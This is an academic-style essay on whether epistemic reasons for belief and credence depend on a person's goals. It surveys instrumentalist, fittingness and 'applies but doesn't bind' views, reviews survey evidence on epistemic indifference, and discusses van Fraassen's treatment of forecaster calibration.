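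The view that reasons for belief come from practical goals faces a further problem. Suppose someone gets good evidence that she may soon lose her job. Believing it would help her, because she would start looking for another job, but it would also worsen her anxiety disorder. On this view, she has one practical reason to believe that she may lose her job and another not to, and nothing marks either as epistemic. Worsnip thinks there must also be a sense of "ought" in which the evidence settles what she ought to believe and her anxiety is irrelevant.

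Instrumentalists who say that following the evidence is a useful rule face Willoughby's dilemma, because the rule's general usefulness doesn't seem to give anyone a reason to follow it when doing so does no good. Worsnip thinks they are worse off than rule-consequentialists in ethics, who hold that people should follow the rules that generally have the best results. Rule-consequentialists can appeal to the moral idea that you shouldn't do what would be disastrous if everyone did it, and Worsnip sees no comparable idea about belief. Hannon and Woodard's account of why communities share rules for forming beliefs comes close to providing one, since nobody could rely on testimony if everyone ignored inconvenient evidence. But it would make the reason to believe depend on what we owe other people, and a castaway who will never speak to anyone again still seems to have a reason to believe what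 she sees.

### Does evidence only give permission?

Steglich-Petersen, in *Epistemic instrumentalism, permissibility, and reasons for belief*, thinks the objection misdescribes what evidence does. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Whiting, evidence that your cakes are burning is also evidence for endlessly many other propositions, including that no dancing monkey is singing the national anthem in the space the cakes occupy. It can't be that you ought to believe all of these, because nobody could, and there would be no point in believing as many as possible. So Steglich-Petersen prefers a weaker norm, on which you may believe something if and only if you have adequate evidence for it.

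He takes reasons to be considerations that help to make a response required, so evidence that only permits a belief is not yet a reason for it. On his view, a person gets a reason to believe what the evidence supports when she has a reason to find out the truth. Someone about to spray a chemical on his lawn has a strong reason to find out whether it harms the environment. Nobody has much reason to find out whether the number of dust specks on a desk is even, so someone who sees conclusive evidence about the dust and forms no belief has done nothing seriously wrong.

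Steglich-Petersen allows that the reason to find out may be categorical. The gardener may have to check the chemical whether he wants to or not, and a flood forecaster could have a reason to get her credences right even if she doesn't care what happens to the town. Steglich-Petersen admits that this version of instrumentalism may be little better for naturalists than the view it opposes. It appeals to him because it makes epistemic reasons part of a wider system of practical reasons.

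One of Worsnip's two replies concerns what makes something permissible. Some acts, such as tapping your hand on your head ten seconds from now, are permissible simply because nothing forbids them. Becoming an artist or a doctor is also permissible, but partly because there are good reasons for each career. Belief is like choosing a career, because you may not believe something unless there is something to be said for it. Worsnip argues that because evidence makes a belief permissible, it is a reason for the belief even where it doesn't require it.

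His other reply is that evidence does require belief once a person is considering the question. Before you read about the dancing monkey, there was nothing wrong with having no attitude to whether it was there. But someone who is asking herself how many unicycles there are in Mexico City has to believe an answer or suspend judgement, and suspending judgement would be a mistake if the evidence is decisive. Steglich-Petersen finds it arbitrary to limit the norm of believing truths to questions that people are considering, since they could then escape an obligation by ignoring the question. But this seems harmless, since people who never make promises have none to keep, and that doesn't cast doubt on the duty to keep promises.

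Even if Steglich-Petersen is right about unicycles, his reply is less useful for calibration. An overconfident forecaster already has a credence that her evidence doesn't support. This violates even the weaker norm, so an instrumentalist still has to explain why that norm gives her a reason to change. Steglich-Petersen models the norm on the general requirement to take the means to one's aims or give up those aims. But a forecaster who has no interest in being right about the rain doesn't seem to have the relevant aim.

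### Reasons that are common but not universal

In *Epistemic instrumentalism and the reason to believe in accord with the evidence*, Sharadin (2016) presents the problem as three claims that can't all be true: the reason to follow the evidence is universal, it is instrumental, and instrumental reasons are never universal. Instrumentalists usually try to reject the last claim by finding either an interest that everyone shares or a way in which true beliefs serve any interest. Sharadin is an instrumentalist, but he thinks both attempts fail.

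Sharadin imagines waking up with the belief, based on no evidence, that it rained in Paris on Napoleon's 22nd birthday. A few minutes later a colleague proves him wrong. All he wants in the meantime is a cup of coffee, and the belief doesn't affect his chances of getting one. Anyone who holds that every false belief puts some goal at risk would have to connect Napoleon's birthday to the coffee, or to some other interest he has during those few minutes, and Sharadin doesn't see how they could.

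Like Willoughby, Sharadin therefore gives up the claim that the reason is universal and holds that it seems universal only because exceptions are so rare.

This doesn't explain why people insist that there is a reason even when a philosopher shows them what looks like an exception. Sharadin offers two explanations. He takes the first from Sinan Dogramaci, who argues that calling beliefs rational or irrational helps people coordinate on shared rules, so that they can rely on one another for information. Admitting exceptions for people with unusual interests would undermine this coordination. Sharadin's second explanation is that apparent exceptions usually aren't real. Someone who thinks she has found a person with nothing to gain from the truth has probably overlooked one of that person's interests.

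These explanations account well for why people might think there is always some reason to follow the evidence. They are less successful with Kelly's observation that the reason is as strong for the indifferent person as for the curious one, since people who share an interest but hold it with very different strengths would have reasons of very different strengths. Dogramaci's suggestion may help, because a practice designed for coordination would have to apply the same standard to everyone. But that would explain why people judge beliefs by one standard without showing that the standard gives each of them an equally strong reason.

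Other philosophers, such as Jonas Olson, simply accept that the indifferent person has no genuine epistemic reason to believe. Worsnip thinks only a large theoretical benefit could justify overriding so many ordinary judgements, and he doesn't think instrumentalism offers one.

### What non-philosophers think

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what people ordinarily judge about such cases. Müller and Díaz (2025), in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, surveyed 189 Americans in one online study and 301 in another. Each participant read one of three stories. Nancy has no desire to know the official beverage of Delaware, but a reliable friend tells her anyway that it is milk. Francine walks past a sign that says the Wagner family gave the city a tree. Romy can't help overhearing a stranger win a bet that the 323rd entry in the Wichita phone directory is Alfred Jules Ayer.

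Müller and Díaz first checked whether participants accepted Kelly's assumptions about such cases. More than half rejected at least one.

| Participants who | First study (189) | Second study (301) |
|---|---|---|
| said she was interested in the truth of the matter | 13 | 20 |
| said she preferred a true belief about it to a false one | 69 | 106 |
| said a true belief would promote her other goals | 24 | 61 |
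| denied that she had reliable information | 50 | 65 |
| rejected at least one assumption | 109 | 174 |

More than a third of the participants in each study thought the woman would rather be right than wrong, even about the phone directory. This supports Sharadin's suspicion that true indifference is rare, or at least that people find it hard to imagine.

Müller and Díaz then looked at the participants who agreed that the woman had reliable information, no interest in the matter and no preference for a true belief. They report 88 such participants in the first study and 152 in the second. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral, these participants' average agreement that she ought to believe the proposition was 5.50 in the first study and 5.63 in the second. The significance tests seem to cover only the 80 and 127 people who accepted every assumption, including that she had no other goals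 at stake, and who averaged 5.44 and 5.64. Most people who accept Kelly's description of the case therefore seem to agree with his verdict.

It is less clear what they were agreeing to. In the first study, participants agreed even more strongly that the woman "has reasons" to believe the proposition (6.19), but Müller and Díaz warn that people may have taken this to be about what explains or motivates her belief. "Ought" is ambiguous too. A bystander who neither knows nor cares whether the blackjack player with 11 wants to win might still say that he ought to double his bet. An instrumentalist who thinks that epistemic norms apply to everyone, but give reasons only to those with a suitable goal, can accept all of these results.

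The studies also tested whether instrumentalist explanations fit people's judgements. In the first study, participants rated how much they agreed that ignoring the information could lead the woman to make bad decisions or form other false beliefs, the dangers Kornblith and Schroeder emphasise. These ratings had almost no relation to whether participants thought she ought to believe the information (correlations of 0.05 and 0.13). In both studies, the only statement that predicted this judgement after controlling for the others was that she should prefer, or develop a preference for, believing in line with the information.

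Müller and Díaz think this favours a view like Steglich-Petersen's, on which epistemic reasons depend on the aims that people should have. But anti-instrumentalists would agree with the statement too, since they think everyone should follow the evidence. Müller and Díaz reply that participants agreed less with a statement of the anti-instrumentalist view, that the woman ought to follow the information whatever anybody prefers. That was true in the first study, where the anti-instrumentalist statement averaged 4.39 and its rival 4.99. In the second study, the anti-instrumentalist statement averaged higher, at 4.82 compared with 4.70. The results therefore don't favour either theory.

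### One false belief for many true ones

Instrumentalism also seems to give people reasons that they don't have. Worsnip imagines an angel who promises that if you believe that 2 + 2 = 5, you will be able to discern the truth about everything else. Believing that 2 + 2 = 5 would then serve almost any goal, including the goal of believing truths. But it would still be irrational. Worsnip agrees that it might make sense to get yourself to believe it if you can, though you would then have acquired one irrational belief for the sake of many true ones.

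Foley limited the epistemic goal to the present partly to avoid such trade-offs. Worsnip finds the restriction arbitrary. People start long investigations because they want to know the answer eventually, and a goal that concerned only the present would give them no reason to begin.

With calibration, the same problem can arise without an angel. Suppose a forecaster has given nine claims a credence of 70% and seven of them have turned out true. If she now gives 70% to a claim she knows is false, seven of the ten claims will be true and her record will be perfectly calibrated. The goal of having a calibrated record therefore gives her a reason to adopt this absurd credence. The goal of a low Brier score gives her no such reason, because the credence adds a penalty of 0.49 that she could avoid by giving the claim a credence of zero. So an instrumentalist about calibration would do better to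 appeal to accuracy. But someone who wants accuracy over a lifetime would still have a reason to accept the angel's offer.

These cases count most strongly against norm-instrumentalism. A source-instrumentalist can agree that believing that 2 + 2 = 5 is irrational, but add that nobody has any reason to be rational in this case. To refute her, an anti-instrumentalist has to claim that you still have a reason not to believe it, and that the angel's offer may outweigh this reason but doesn't remove it.

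### Believing something because of the evidence

In *Basing Beliefs on Epistemic Reasons* (2025), McGrath argues that instrumentalists do a poor job of accounting for beliefs based on reasons. Somebody sees the pouring rain and concludes that the picnic will be cancelled, or an estate agent reads a client's financial statements and concludes that the client can't afford a certain house. These people have good reasons for their beliefs and hold them for those reasons, which may be part of what makes the beliefs justified. McGrath's objection is to the instrumentalist view that having such a reason requires not only evidence but also having, or having reason to have, a relevant cognitive goal.

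Someone who sees rain draws a conclusion about her picnic without considering whether she wants a true belief about it. Similarly, in Worsnip's unicycle example, if you see strong evidence for the figure of 5,327, you will normally just be convinced. Many philosophers think that normative reasons must be able to motivate people. Worsnip therefore finds it odd to claim that evidence is a reason because of its connection to a goal, when that connection plays no part in how evidence convinces anyone.

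Instrumentalists can reply that goals often stay in the background. A traveller may leave the house at half past five because her train goes at six, without thinking about her desire to get home, although she would have no reason to leave without that desire. Perhaps curiosity is a similar background goal for beliefs. The comparison fails for people who are indifferent, though. Someone who doesn't want to go anywhere will read a timetable without getting up, but someone with no interest in unicycles will still believe the figure. As Worsnip acknowledges, this fact about what moves people doesn't settle what reasons they have. But it does count against the idea that reasons for belief are strange if they don't depend on goals, because people respond to evidence regardless of their goals every day.

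### Evidence and fittingness

Worsnip's own view starts from emotions. Suppose a tiger in front of you is growling and preparing to pounce. These facts are very good reasons to be afraid. Now suppose tigers can smell fear and are more likely to attack people who are afraid. Being afraid would then serve none of your goals, but you would still, in a perfectly good sense, have reasons to be afraid. In the run-up to the 2024 American election, Worsnip also imagined someone who feared that state legislatures would try to overturn the results. The fear made her miserable and didn't help her prevent anything. It would be very odd to tell her that she therefore had no reason to be afraid.

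Worsnip explains these cases by saying that danger makes fear fitting, meaning that a dangerous thing merits fear. Evidence makes belief fitting in roughly the same way, and epistemic reasons are the considerations that bear on whether a belief is fitting. The woman who may lose her job has an epistemic reason to believe it because of her evidence. Her anxiety doesn't affect whether the belief is fitting, just as the tiger's sense of smell doesn't make it any less dangerous.

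Instrumentalists claim theoretical unity as an advantage because they explain reasons for belief and reasons for action in the same way. But belief resembles fear, hope, regret and admiration more than it resembles action, since all are attitudes to some object. Nobody thinks that people share a goal of regretting all and only what is regrettable. If reasons for these attitudes don't come from goals, instrumentalism fails to explain the reasons for most attitudes, and a theory that groups belief with the other attitudes unifies more.

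Carter takes the opposite side in *Epistemic Normativity is not Independent of our Goals*, comparing a belief to a basketball shot, which can be successful and skilful without anyone having had a reason to take it. Worsnip replies that a basketball doesn't merit being shot, whereas a proposition can merit belief. Whether this answers Carter depends on what "merit" means. If a tiger merits fear only in the sense that fear would represent it correctly, then fittingness is another standard that someone can meet without having a reason to meet it. Worsnip maintains that fittingness always provides reasons, mainly because of how people talk about fear and belief.

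If Worsnip is right, the forecaster has a reason to lower her credence in rain that doesn't depend on her salary or her picnics, because her evidence makes a low credence fitting and hers is high. But this reason applies only to her credence about one day, not to her calibration as a whole. On his view, calibration matters because people whose credences fit good evidence tend to be calibrated.

Her record can also be evidence. If she learns that it rained on only 5.5% of the days when she was 20% confident of rain, she has a reason, whatever her goals, to think rain is less than 20% likely the next time she feels that confident. But she has to learn the figure first, and keeping records is more like counting unicycles than like believing the result of a count. On Worsnip's argument, then, a forecaster has a reason to correct a miscalibration she knows about, but no reason to check her calibration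 unless something she cares about, or ought to care about, depends on it.

### Is "follow your goals" any less mysterious?

Instrumentalists often say that their opponents leave epistemic reasons unexplained. Worsnip replies by comparing the two sides' principles. Anti-instrumentalists hold that you have a strong reason to believe a proposition when your evidence supports it, and instrumentalists hold that you have one when believing it would further your goals. These principles have the same form, and Worsnip can't see why a naturalist should find one more respectable than the other. Instrumentalists use their principle to explain why people should follow the evidence, but they have very little to say about why the principle itself is true. Their principle isn't obviously true either, as the case of the man with an urge to turn on every radio he sees shows.

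Instrumentalists, like their opponents, need facts about what the evidence supports, even if those facts seem more mysterious than ordinary psychological facts about goals. They recommend following the evidence as a means to people's goals, and they don't claim that a person's goals determine what her evidence supports.

Instrumentalists could instead argue that their view is simpler. Almost everyone accepts that goals give people some reasons for action, so anti-instrumentalists seem to need a second principle that instrumentalists don't. Worsnip would say that everyone needs the second principle anyway to explain reasons for fear and regret. An instrumentalist can avoid it only by claiming that you have no reason to fear a tiger that can smell fear, since fearing it wouldn't serve your goals.

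Cowie (*In defence of instrumentalism about epistemic normativity*, 2014) agrees that the traditional argument from naturalism won't persuade opponents. Cowie argues instead from the coincidence, which Willoughby also finds suspicious, that people have reasons to follow the evidence and that following it is useful. The comparison with fear strengthens the reply that truth explains both. Danger makes fear fitting, and it usually makes fear useful too, because people who are afraid run away from things that could hurt them. This explains why the two normally coincide without deriving the fittingness from the usefulness. Cowie could still ask why a fitting attitude is one that anyone has a reason to hold. Worsnip treats it as a basic fact that fittingness gives reasons, just as instrumentalists treat it as basic that goals do.

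## The view that epistemic standards hold for everyone but bind only those with the goal

A third group of philosophers rejects Worsnip's claim that the fact that an attitude is fitting always gives someone a reason to have it. They agree with him that a forecaster whose evidence points to dry weather makes a mistake if she expects rain, whatever she wants. But they think this only makes her credence a bad one by epistemic standards, as a move can be bad by the standards of chess. On their view, she has a reason to change it only if something she wants, or something worth having, depends on her being right about the weather. This position combines source-instrumentalism with a standard that applies to everyone.

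### The best move in a game you needn't win

Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, imagines a chess player who doesn't care about the result and whose victory would badly distress her opponent. Her best option is to move her queen, which her opponent will otherwise pin within two moves. Papineau agrees that this move is best but denies that she ought to make it, because people who call a move "best" assume that winning is worthwhile, and here it isn't. He thinks people who use words such as "justified" and "rational" similarly assume that avoiding false beliefs is valuable, which is usually but not always true.

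Papineau accepts that people often ought to seek the truth, but for ordinary moral and personal reasons. Doctors have a moral duty to find out how to cure diseases, and he has a personal reason to know when Tottenham Hotspur are playing. Drivers likewise have a moral duty to be careful, and nobody concludes from this that there is a special "automotive" kind of normativity. Where no moral, personal or aesthetic value is at stake, as with the names of the kings of ancient Assyria, he sees nothing wrong with believing something false. In a note, he adds that these reasons arise when an end is valuable, whether or not anyone has adopted it as a goal.

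One of Papineau's examples is John, who has an untreatable cancer that runs in his family. A simple test would reveal it, but John feels well, is sure he is healthy and never takes the test, so he avoids a great deal of distress. Papineau asks how anyone would weigh the wrong of John's false belief against that distress, if false beliefs were wrong in some special way. Worsnip could answer that there is nothing to weigh, because John's evidence determines what he epistemically ought to believe, while whether to take the test is a practical question, like whether to count the unicycles in Mexico City. Papineau notes that the people in his examples avoid evidence or seek more of it, and that none of them ignores evidence they already have. The two sides disagree about people who believe something contrary to the evidence they have.

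*Hypothetical and Categorical Epistemic Normativity* reconstructs Harvey Siegel's argument that instrumentalism undermines itself. Suppose Mark smokes and wants better health. The rule "to improve your health, stop smoking" binds him only if he justifiably believes that stopping would help. If the rules for justified belief also depend on goals, they bind him only if he justifiably believes that following them serves his goals, which requires a further rule, and so on forever. Siegel concludes that some epistemic rules must be categorical. Distinguishing between a rule that applies to someone and one that binds him helps answer this argument, because the regress starts only if a rule must bind Mark before his belief can be justified. A betting rule applies even to a blackjack player who is trying to lose. If a rule for justified belief likewise only has to apply to Mark, his belief can be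 justified without any further rule binding him.

### Whether to have a view, and which view to have

Steglich-Petersen states the position more precisely in *How to be a teleologist about epistemic reasons*, which predates the paper on permissibility. He distinguishes a reason to form a belief about a matter from a reason to believe a particular answer. A cycling fan has a reason to have views about the Tour de France, and a citizen may have a duty to have views about the candidates in an election. These reasons depend on the value of having a view, whereas an epistemic reason to believe a particular answer depends only on the evidence. Someone who expects a quiz question about the Moon landings may have a reason to form a view about them before she has any evidence.

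The two kinds of reason also differ when the reasons on each side are equally balanced. You may choose either croquet or swimming if you would enjoy them equally, but, as the philosopher Jonathan Dancy observed, you may not pick a side when the evidence for and against a proposition is equally strong.

Steglich-Petersen connects them in a principle he labels (T):

*Necessarily, if someone has an epistemic reason to believe a proposition, then, if she has an all-things-considered reason to form a belief about it, she ought to believe it.*

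An all-things-considered reason settles what a person ought to do once she has weighed everything. A voter with a great deal at stake has such a reason to form a view about a candidate's healthcare policy, but without evidence she shouldn't believe anything in particular about it. Once she gets good evidence that the candidate supports universal healthcare, she ought to believe that he does. By contrast, a man with excellent evidence that the number of dust specks on his desk is even has an epistemic reason to believe it, but he has no reason to have a view, so it isn't true that he ought to believe it. If a billionaire then offers him a prize for forming a belief about whether the number is even, the prize gives him a reason to have a view, and he ought to believe that the number is even because his evidence supports it.

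Steglich-Petersen explains the principle by comparing belief with travel. Whether or not you have a reason to go to London, it is true of you that if you have one, you ought to go to the airport. He calls this a hypothetical instrumental reason, a reason to take the best available means to an aim that you may or may not have reason to pursue. He thinks epistemic reasons are like this. The aim is to form a belief about whether something is true, and the means is to believe the answer the evidence supports.

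This lets him agree with much of what Kelly says. Giving someone evidence gives her an epistemic reason, regardless of what she wants. Only the further question of whether she ought to believe anything depends on the value of having a view.

One worry is that this view makes epistemic reasons seem trivial. Countless conditionals, such as "if you have a reason to call your mother, you ought to turn on your phone", are true of everybody all the time. Steglich-Petersen replies that people have reason to form beliefs about a great many things, so the epistemic conditional often leads to a real "ought".

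The principle's wording also causes trouble, because Steglich-Petersen uses "if" in the logician's sense, in which a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. The man with the dusty desk has no reason to have a view. So it is true that if he has such a reason, he ought to believe that the number is even, but it is equally true that if he has such a reason, he ought to believe that it is odd. The conditional therefore doesn't settle what he ought to believe in cases like this, where the account needs it to. Worsnip avoids the problem by saying that a person has an epistemic reason to believe something if, were she to have the goal of believing the truth about it, she would have a genuine reason to believe it.

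### A credence of 0.7

Steglich-Petersen also gives a version of (T) for degrees of belief. If someone has an epistemic reason to believe a proposition to a certain degree, and an all-things-considered reason to form a belief about it, she ought to believe it to that degree. If her reason to form a belief is weaker, she ought to hold that degree of belief only if there are no opposing reasons.

Suppose two people have the same evidence, which supports a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tonight in a distant valley. One runs a campsite there that may flood, and the other has no interest in the valley. The evidence supports 0.7 for both, but the other person needn't have any credence about the valley, whereas the campsite owner ought to have that credence, and a lot depends on it. The evidence determines the number, while how strong the "ought" is depends on the importance of the question.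 This accounts for Kelly's observation that evidence is no stronger for people who care about the answer.

But suppose the person with no interest in the valley already has a credence of 0.9. The principle doesn't imply that she ought to lower it, because she has no reason to form a view. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper, in *Instrumental reasons for belief*, fill this gap with a coherence rule that requires people to take the means to their aims or give up those aims. An arsonist who needs petrol to burn down his neighbour's house can satisfy this rule by giving up his plan. If every belief aims at the truth, the person with the credence of 0.9 must either move to 0.7 or stop having a view. This verdict is plausible, but it depends on whether belief has such an aim.

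Steglich-Petersen and Skipper also change what determines the strength of an epistemic reason. If you are thinking of giving your niece a rubber duck, you have a strong reason to find out whether it contains harmful chemicals. On their account, the strength of your reason to believe that it does depends both on how much the question matters and on how probable the evidence makes it. A stranger with the same evidence and less at stake would therefore have a weaker reason, which is the result Kelly found implausible. They reply that people overlook this because they leave part of the reason unsaid when they talk about epistemic reasons. The earlier account, which kept the strength of the reason to find out separate from the strength of the reason to believe, doesn't need this explanation.

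### Beliefs as shots

Carter defends Ernest Sosa's telic virtue epistemology, which evaluates beliefs as attempts at an aim. An assassin's shot from 100 feet may be excellent even though it is morally abominable and he had no reason to take it. When we call it excellent, we evaluate it as a shot, just as we evaluate a sharp knife as a knife.

Sosa and Carter evaluate beliefs in the same terms as basketball shots. A shot can go in, it can be competent (taken in a way that reliably succeeds), or it can be apt, meaning that it goes in because it was competent. A competent belief is justified, and an apt belief is knowledge. These standards don't give anyone a reason to take the shot or hold the belief. Sosa writes that "truth is not per se substantively valuable", and he thinks many truths are worthless unless somebody is curious about them or has another reason to pursue them.

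Carter does think there are real reasons to conduct inquiries in particular ways, but he considers them ethical reasons. For example, someone whose only basis for believing that cruelty is wrong is a teacher's word may know that it is wrong and still have a moral reason to think about it further.

Carter and Worsnip agree that goals don't create purely epistemic reasons for belief, but Worsnip thinks such reasons exist without goals, while Carter thinks there are none. Goals still matter in Carter's theory, because a belief counts as good or bad only relative to an aim. Ralph Wedgwood objected that beliefs "are not little archers armed with little bows and arrows". Carter answers that the believer does the aiming. A driver's belief that a car has just passed her aims at truth without her intending anything. But someone who asks herself a question and settles it is trying to get the answer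 right through competence rather than luck. She gathers evidence to prepare for her judgment, much as a golfer lines up a putt before hitting the ball.

The comparison needs adjusting for credences, since a credence of 0.7 neither hits nor misses. An archery target with rings is a better model, with the Brier score measuring the distance from the centre. Calibration then corresponds to the shooter's form, because it can be seen only over many shots.

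Along with his reply that a basketball doesn't merit being shot, Worsnip explains where he thinks his opponents go wrong, an explanation he takes from the philosophers Christopher Howard and Stephanie Leary. Many activities, such as tying knots and playing chess, have conditions for success or correctness, and these plainly give nobody a reason to take part. Far fewer things have conditions for being fitting. Philosophers who confuse the two kinds of condition wrongly conclude that the standards for belief no more provide reasons than the standards for knots do. Worsnip also challenges Carter to extend the theory to fear and regret, which are hard to see as attempts at anything.

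Carter could reply that fear, like the driver's belief, has an aim the person doesn't intend, and that fear's aim is to register danger. On this view, fear of a real tiger achieves its aim and so is a good instance of fear, but this doesn't give the frightened person a reason to be afraid. Most people would find that odd, but Carter could accept it.

*Epistemic normativity as autotelic* (2025) offers a different objection to the comparison, arguing that judgement isn't like archery. We assess an archer's shot by a result it may bring about, which is separate from the shooting itself. If judgement carries its own standard, it is a mistake to look for a further goal behind it.

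### Does belief aim at truth?

J. David Velleman suggested that to believe something is to accept it with the aim of thereby accepting a truth. This distinguishes believing that it will rain from supposing so for the sake of argument, which you can do while knowing that it won't. Nishi Shah pointed to a related feature of deliberation called transparency. If you ask yourself whether to believe that it will rain, you immediately turn to the question of whether it will rain. This doesn't happen when you ask whether to imagine rain. Shah explained the difference by proposing that anyone who thinks of an attitude as a belief already thinks of it as subject to a standard of truth.

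Transparency seems to apply to credences too, since someone who asks how confident to be about rain ends up asking how likely rain is. A forecaster therefore can't arrive at a credence of 20% by reflecting that the channel pays for 20%. If she ends up believing the channel's figures, she must have come to believe them indirectly, such as by noticing only the days when it rained.

If belief by nature has truth as its aim or standard, that explains why the standard applies even to people with no interest in a question. Some philosophers conclude that it also binds those people. Papineau thinks this doesn't follow. He agrees that beliefs aim at truth, but he explains the aim by evolution. Desires have the function of producing particular results, such as getting food, and beliefs have the function of carrying information about which actions will produce those results, so beliefs have to respond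 to evidence rather than to wishes. But a biological function isn't a reason, and people have no duty to be aggressive even though evolution gave them hormones that make them aggressive in competition.

Papineau also imagines people he calls "schmelievers", whose states of mind track the truth and guide action as beliefs do, but who have no general rule that such states should be true. He sees nothing wrong with a schmeliever's careless opinion about the blades of grass on a lawn, even if we refuse to call it a belief. Even if human beings can't help respecting their evidence, it doesn't follow that they ought to. If you could win a valuable bet by not blinking when something harmless flew at your eyes, you would blink anyway, but you would have no reason to.

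Kelly makes a similar point against instrumentalists who try to derive a personal goal from the aim of belief. The seminar handout *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011) sets out his analogy. The aim of any heart is to pump blood, but it doesn't follow that someone with a heart has the aim that it pump blood. Someone in despair might want hers to stop. In the same way, a person can have beliefs that aim at truth without having that aim herself.

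The analogy with the heart defeats the attempt to give everyone the goal of truth. It also undermines Steglich-Petersen and Skipper's rule of coherence when a belief's aim is merely its function, because a person hardly seems incoherent for failing to serve her heart's aim. But it fits the view that standards apply even to people they don't bind, since a doctor can tell that a heart is working badly without asking what its owner wants.

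Others doubt that belief involves aiming at all. In *Judgment's aimless heart*, Vermaire argues from the structure of aimed activity that an aim of believing the truth does not guide people when they reason their way to a new judgement. If he is right, this counts against Carter's account of judgement, but it may not affect Papineau's biological account, which doesn't require anyone to aim at anything.

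### Why not a goal of believing falsehoods?

Kelly also considers instrumentalists who evaluate beliefs by a goal that the believer may not have. He objects that they are no longer evaluating instrumental rationality, which depends on the goals a person actually has. The handout offers them two answers. The first is that many philosophers now think instrumental reasons come from what a person has reason to pursue, regardless of what she actually pursues. The second is that defenders can stop calling epistemic rationality a kind of instrumental rationality and evaluate beliefs by how well they serve truth. Someone who holds that epistemic standards apply even to people they don't bind can accept the second answer.

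Worsnip calls the hypothetical view perhaps the best version of instrumentalism, but he raises a harder objection, drawing on Peter Railton. We can define what someone "epistemically ought" to believe as what she ought to believe if her only goal is to believe truths and avoid falsehoods. But we can just as easily define what she "counter-epistemically ought" to believe by supposing that her only goal is to believe falsehoods and avoid truths. Worsnip asks why we should criticise someone who has neither goal for ignoring the epistemic standard any more than for ignoring the counter-epistemic one.

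The counter-epistemic standard is just as precise for credences. If the chance of rain is 0.7, a credence of *r* has an expected Brier score of 0.21 + (*r* − 0.7)². The person who wants accuracy should choose 0.7, which scores 0.21, while the person who wants to be as inaccurate as possible should choose 0, which scores 0.70. In general, the second person should be certain that the less likely outcome will happen.

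Defenders can reply that the epistemic and counter-epistemic standards differ in their connection to belief. Knives are for cutting, so a standard that favors sharpness fits them in a way that one calling blunt knives "counter-good" does not. If Papineau is right about what beliefs are for, the epistemic standard likewise fits the job beliefs do. People also have a use for true beliefs every day and almost never want false ones, which is why they have words such as "justified" and no counter-epistemic vocabulary. Someone who wanted false beliefs would first have to work out what the evidence supports to believe the opposite.

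These replies explain why one standard is worth having and the other is a philosopher's invention. They are less decisive against rivals closer to the ordinary standard. Someone who wants to minimise the absolute rather than the squared difference between her credence and the truth also wants to be close to the truth. But when the chance of rain is 0.7, she minimises the expected difference by being certain of rain. The claim that belief aims at truth therefore doesn't fully explain why 0.7 is the correct credence. A defender would have to say more about what credences are for, perhaps that they guide choices in which the actual odds matter.

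Worsnip also asks in what sense the epistemic "ought" is normative if it has no bearing on what anyone ought to believe overall. Papineau can answer that it isn't normative by itself, just as "best move" in chess isn't. This answer is consistent, but it implies that being mistaken gives the indifferent believer no reason to correct her belief.

### Criticising people who don't care

Stephen Grimm thinks this misses something in ordinary criticism. According to the handout, he objects to Sosa that when we call a belief unjustified, we seem to reproach the believer as well as rate her performance. If I accept that one of my beliefs is unjustified, I also seem to have a reason to do something about it. A blackjack player who is trying to lose can be pleased to learn that his bet was poor by the usual standard, but a believer can't so easily be pleased to learn that her belief is unfounded.

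*Hypothetical and Categorical Epistemic Normativity* argues, much as Hannon and Woodard would, that we reproach people for unjustified beliefs because we rely on one another for information. We also depend on the decisions of drivers, colleagues and governments, so people with unjustified beliefs let us down even if they don't care about truth. Sometimes they really are to blame, but the blame is moral. For example, a grocer who ignores signs that his milk has gone off is to blame because he has a duty to his customers.

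The paper supports this by comparing how we would react to two things a stranger on the other side of the world might do. If she ignored most of the evidence, concluded that alien spacecraft regularly visit the earth, and never told anyone, most of us would only find her odd. If she tortured a stray cat to death, we would be appalled, although that wouldn't affect us either. So our concern about unjustified beliefs seems to depend on our interests in a way that our concern about cruelty doesn't. The comparison is a little unfair, because torturing a cat is a very serious wrong. A trivial broken promise on the other side of the world wouldn't trouble us much either, but many people would still say that the person had a reason to keep it.

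Defenders can use transparency to answer Grimm's point about one's own beliefs. If a forecaster has a credence of 0.7 in rain and concludes that her evidence makes rain unlikely, she will normally become less confident, because that conclusion settles how confident to be. She doesn't first need a reason to care about her mistake. The blackjack player can admit that his bet was poor and still leave his chips on the table, because a bet, unlike a credence, can stay the same when he changes his mind about the odds.

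## Which goals give a reason to be calibrated

The case for calibration depends a good deal on what calibration is good for, whoever is right about the authority of epistemic norms. An instrumentalist has to name a goal that calibration serves. Even on Worsnip's view, a forecaster has a reason to check her record only if something she cares about, or ought to care about, depends on it. Some philosophers have treated calibration as worth having for its own sake, and if it were, no further goal would be needed.

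### Calibration in the place of truth

A belief that it will rain is right if it rains, but a credence of 0.8 can't be right in this way. Van Fraassen (1983) remarks in *Calibration* that a meteorologist who announces an 80% chance of rain may look proud if it rains but needn't look ashamed if it doesn't. He proposes that calibration does for credences what truth does for theories. The meteorologist's credences are vindicated if, over the year, it rained on 80% of the days to which she gave an 80% chance of rain.

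Van Fraassen distinguishes being vindicated from being reasonable. The reviews you had read determine whether it was reasonable to go to a play, but your decision is vindicated only if the play turns out to be good. The two are connected, because it is unreasonable to adopt an attitude that nothing could vindicate. Other philosophers had already applied this test to credences by treating them as betting odds, and had shown that someone whose credences break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Van Fraassen makes the same argument using calibration instead of money.

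Suppose that on a December morning in Toronto you read in an almanac that about one day in five brings precipitation, and you adopt a credence of 1/5 in precipitation. Then you see a cold, overcast sky and adopt a credence of 1/3 in snow. Snow is a kind of precipitation, so in any group of days precipitation must be at least as frequent as snow. Your two credences therefore can't both match the frequencies in the same group, whatever the weather. Van Fraassen and Abner Shimony each proved a general result of this kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Given suitable rules about which propositions count as alike, credences can be perfectly calibrated in some possible world only if they obey the laws of probability.

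The rules about likeness matter because the forecasters' convention of grouping all propositions given the same number is too crude. In another of van Fraassen's examples, someone gives the same three credences on each of 100 days: 30% for rain, 50% for rain or snow, and 30% for rain, snow or hail. It never rains, it snows on 50 days, and it hails on ten others. Of the 200 propositions given 30%, 60 are true, so the record is perfectly calibrated. Yet this person thinks rain, snow or hail is less likely than rain or snow, which is absurd.

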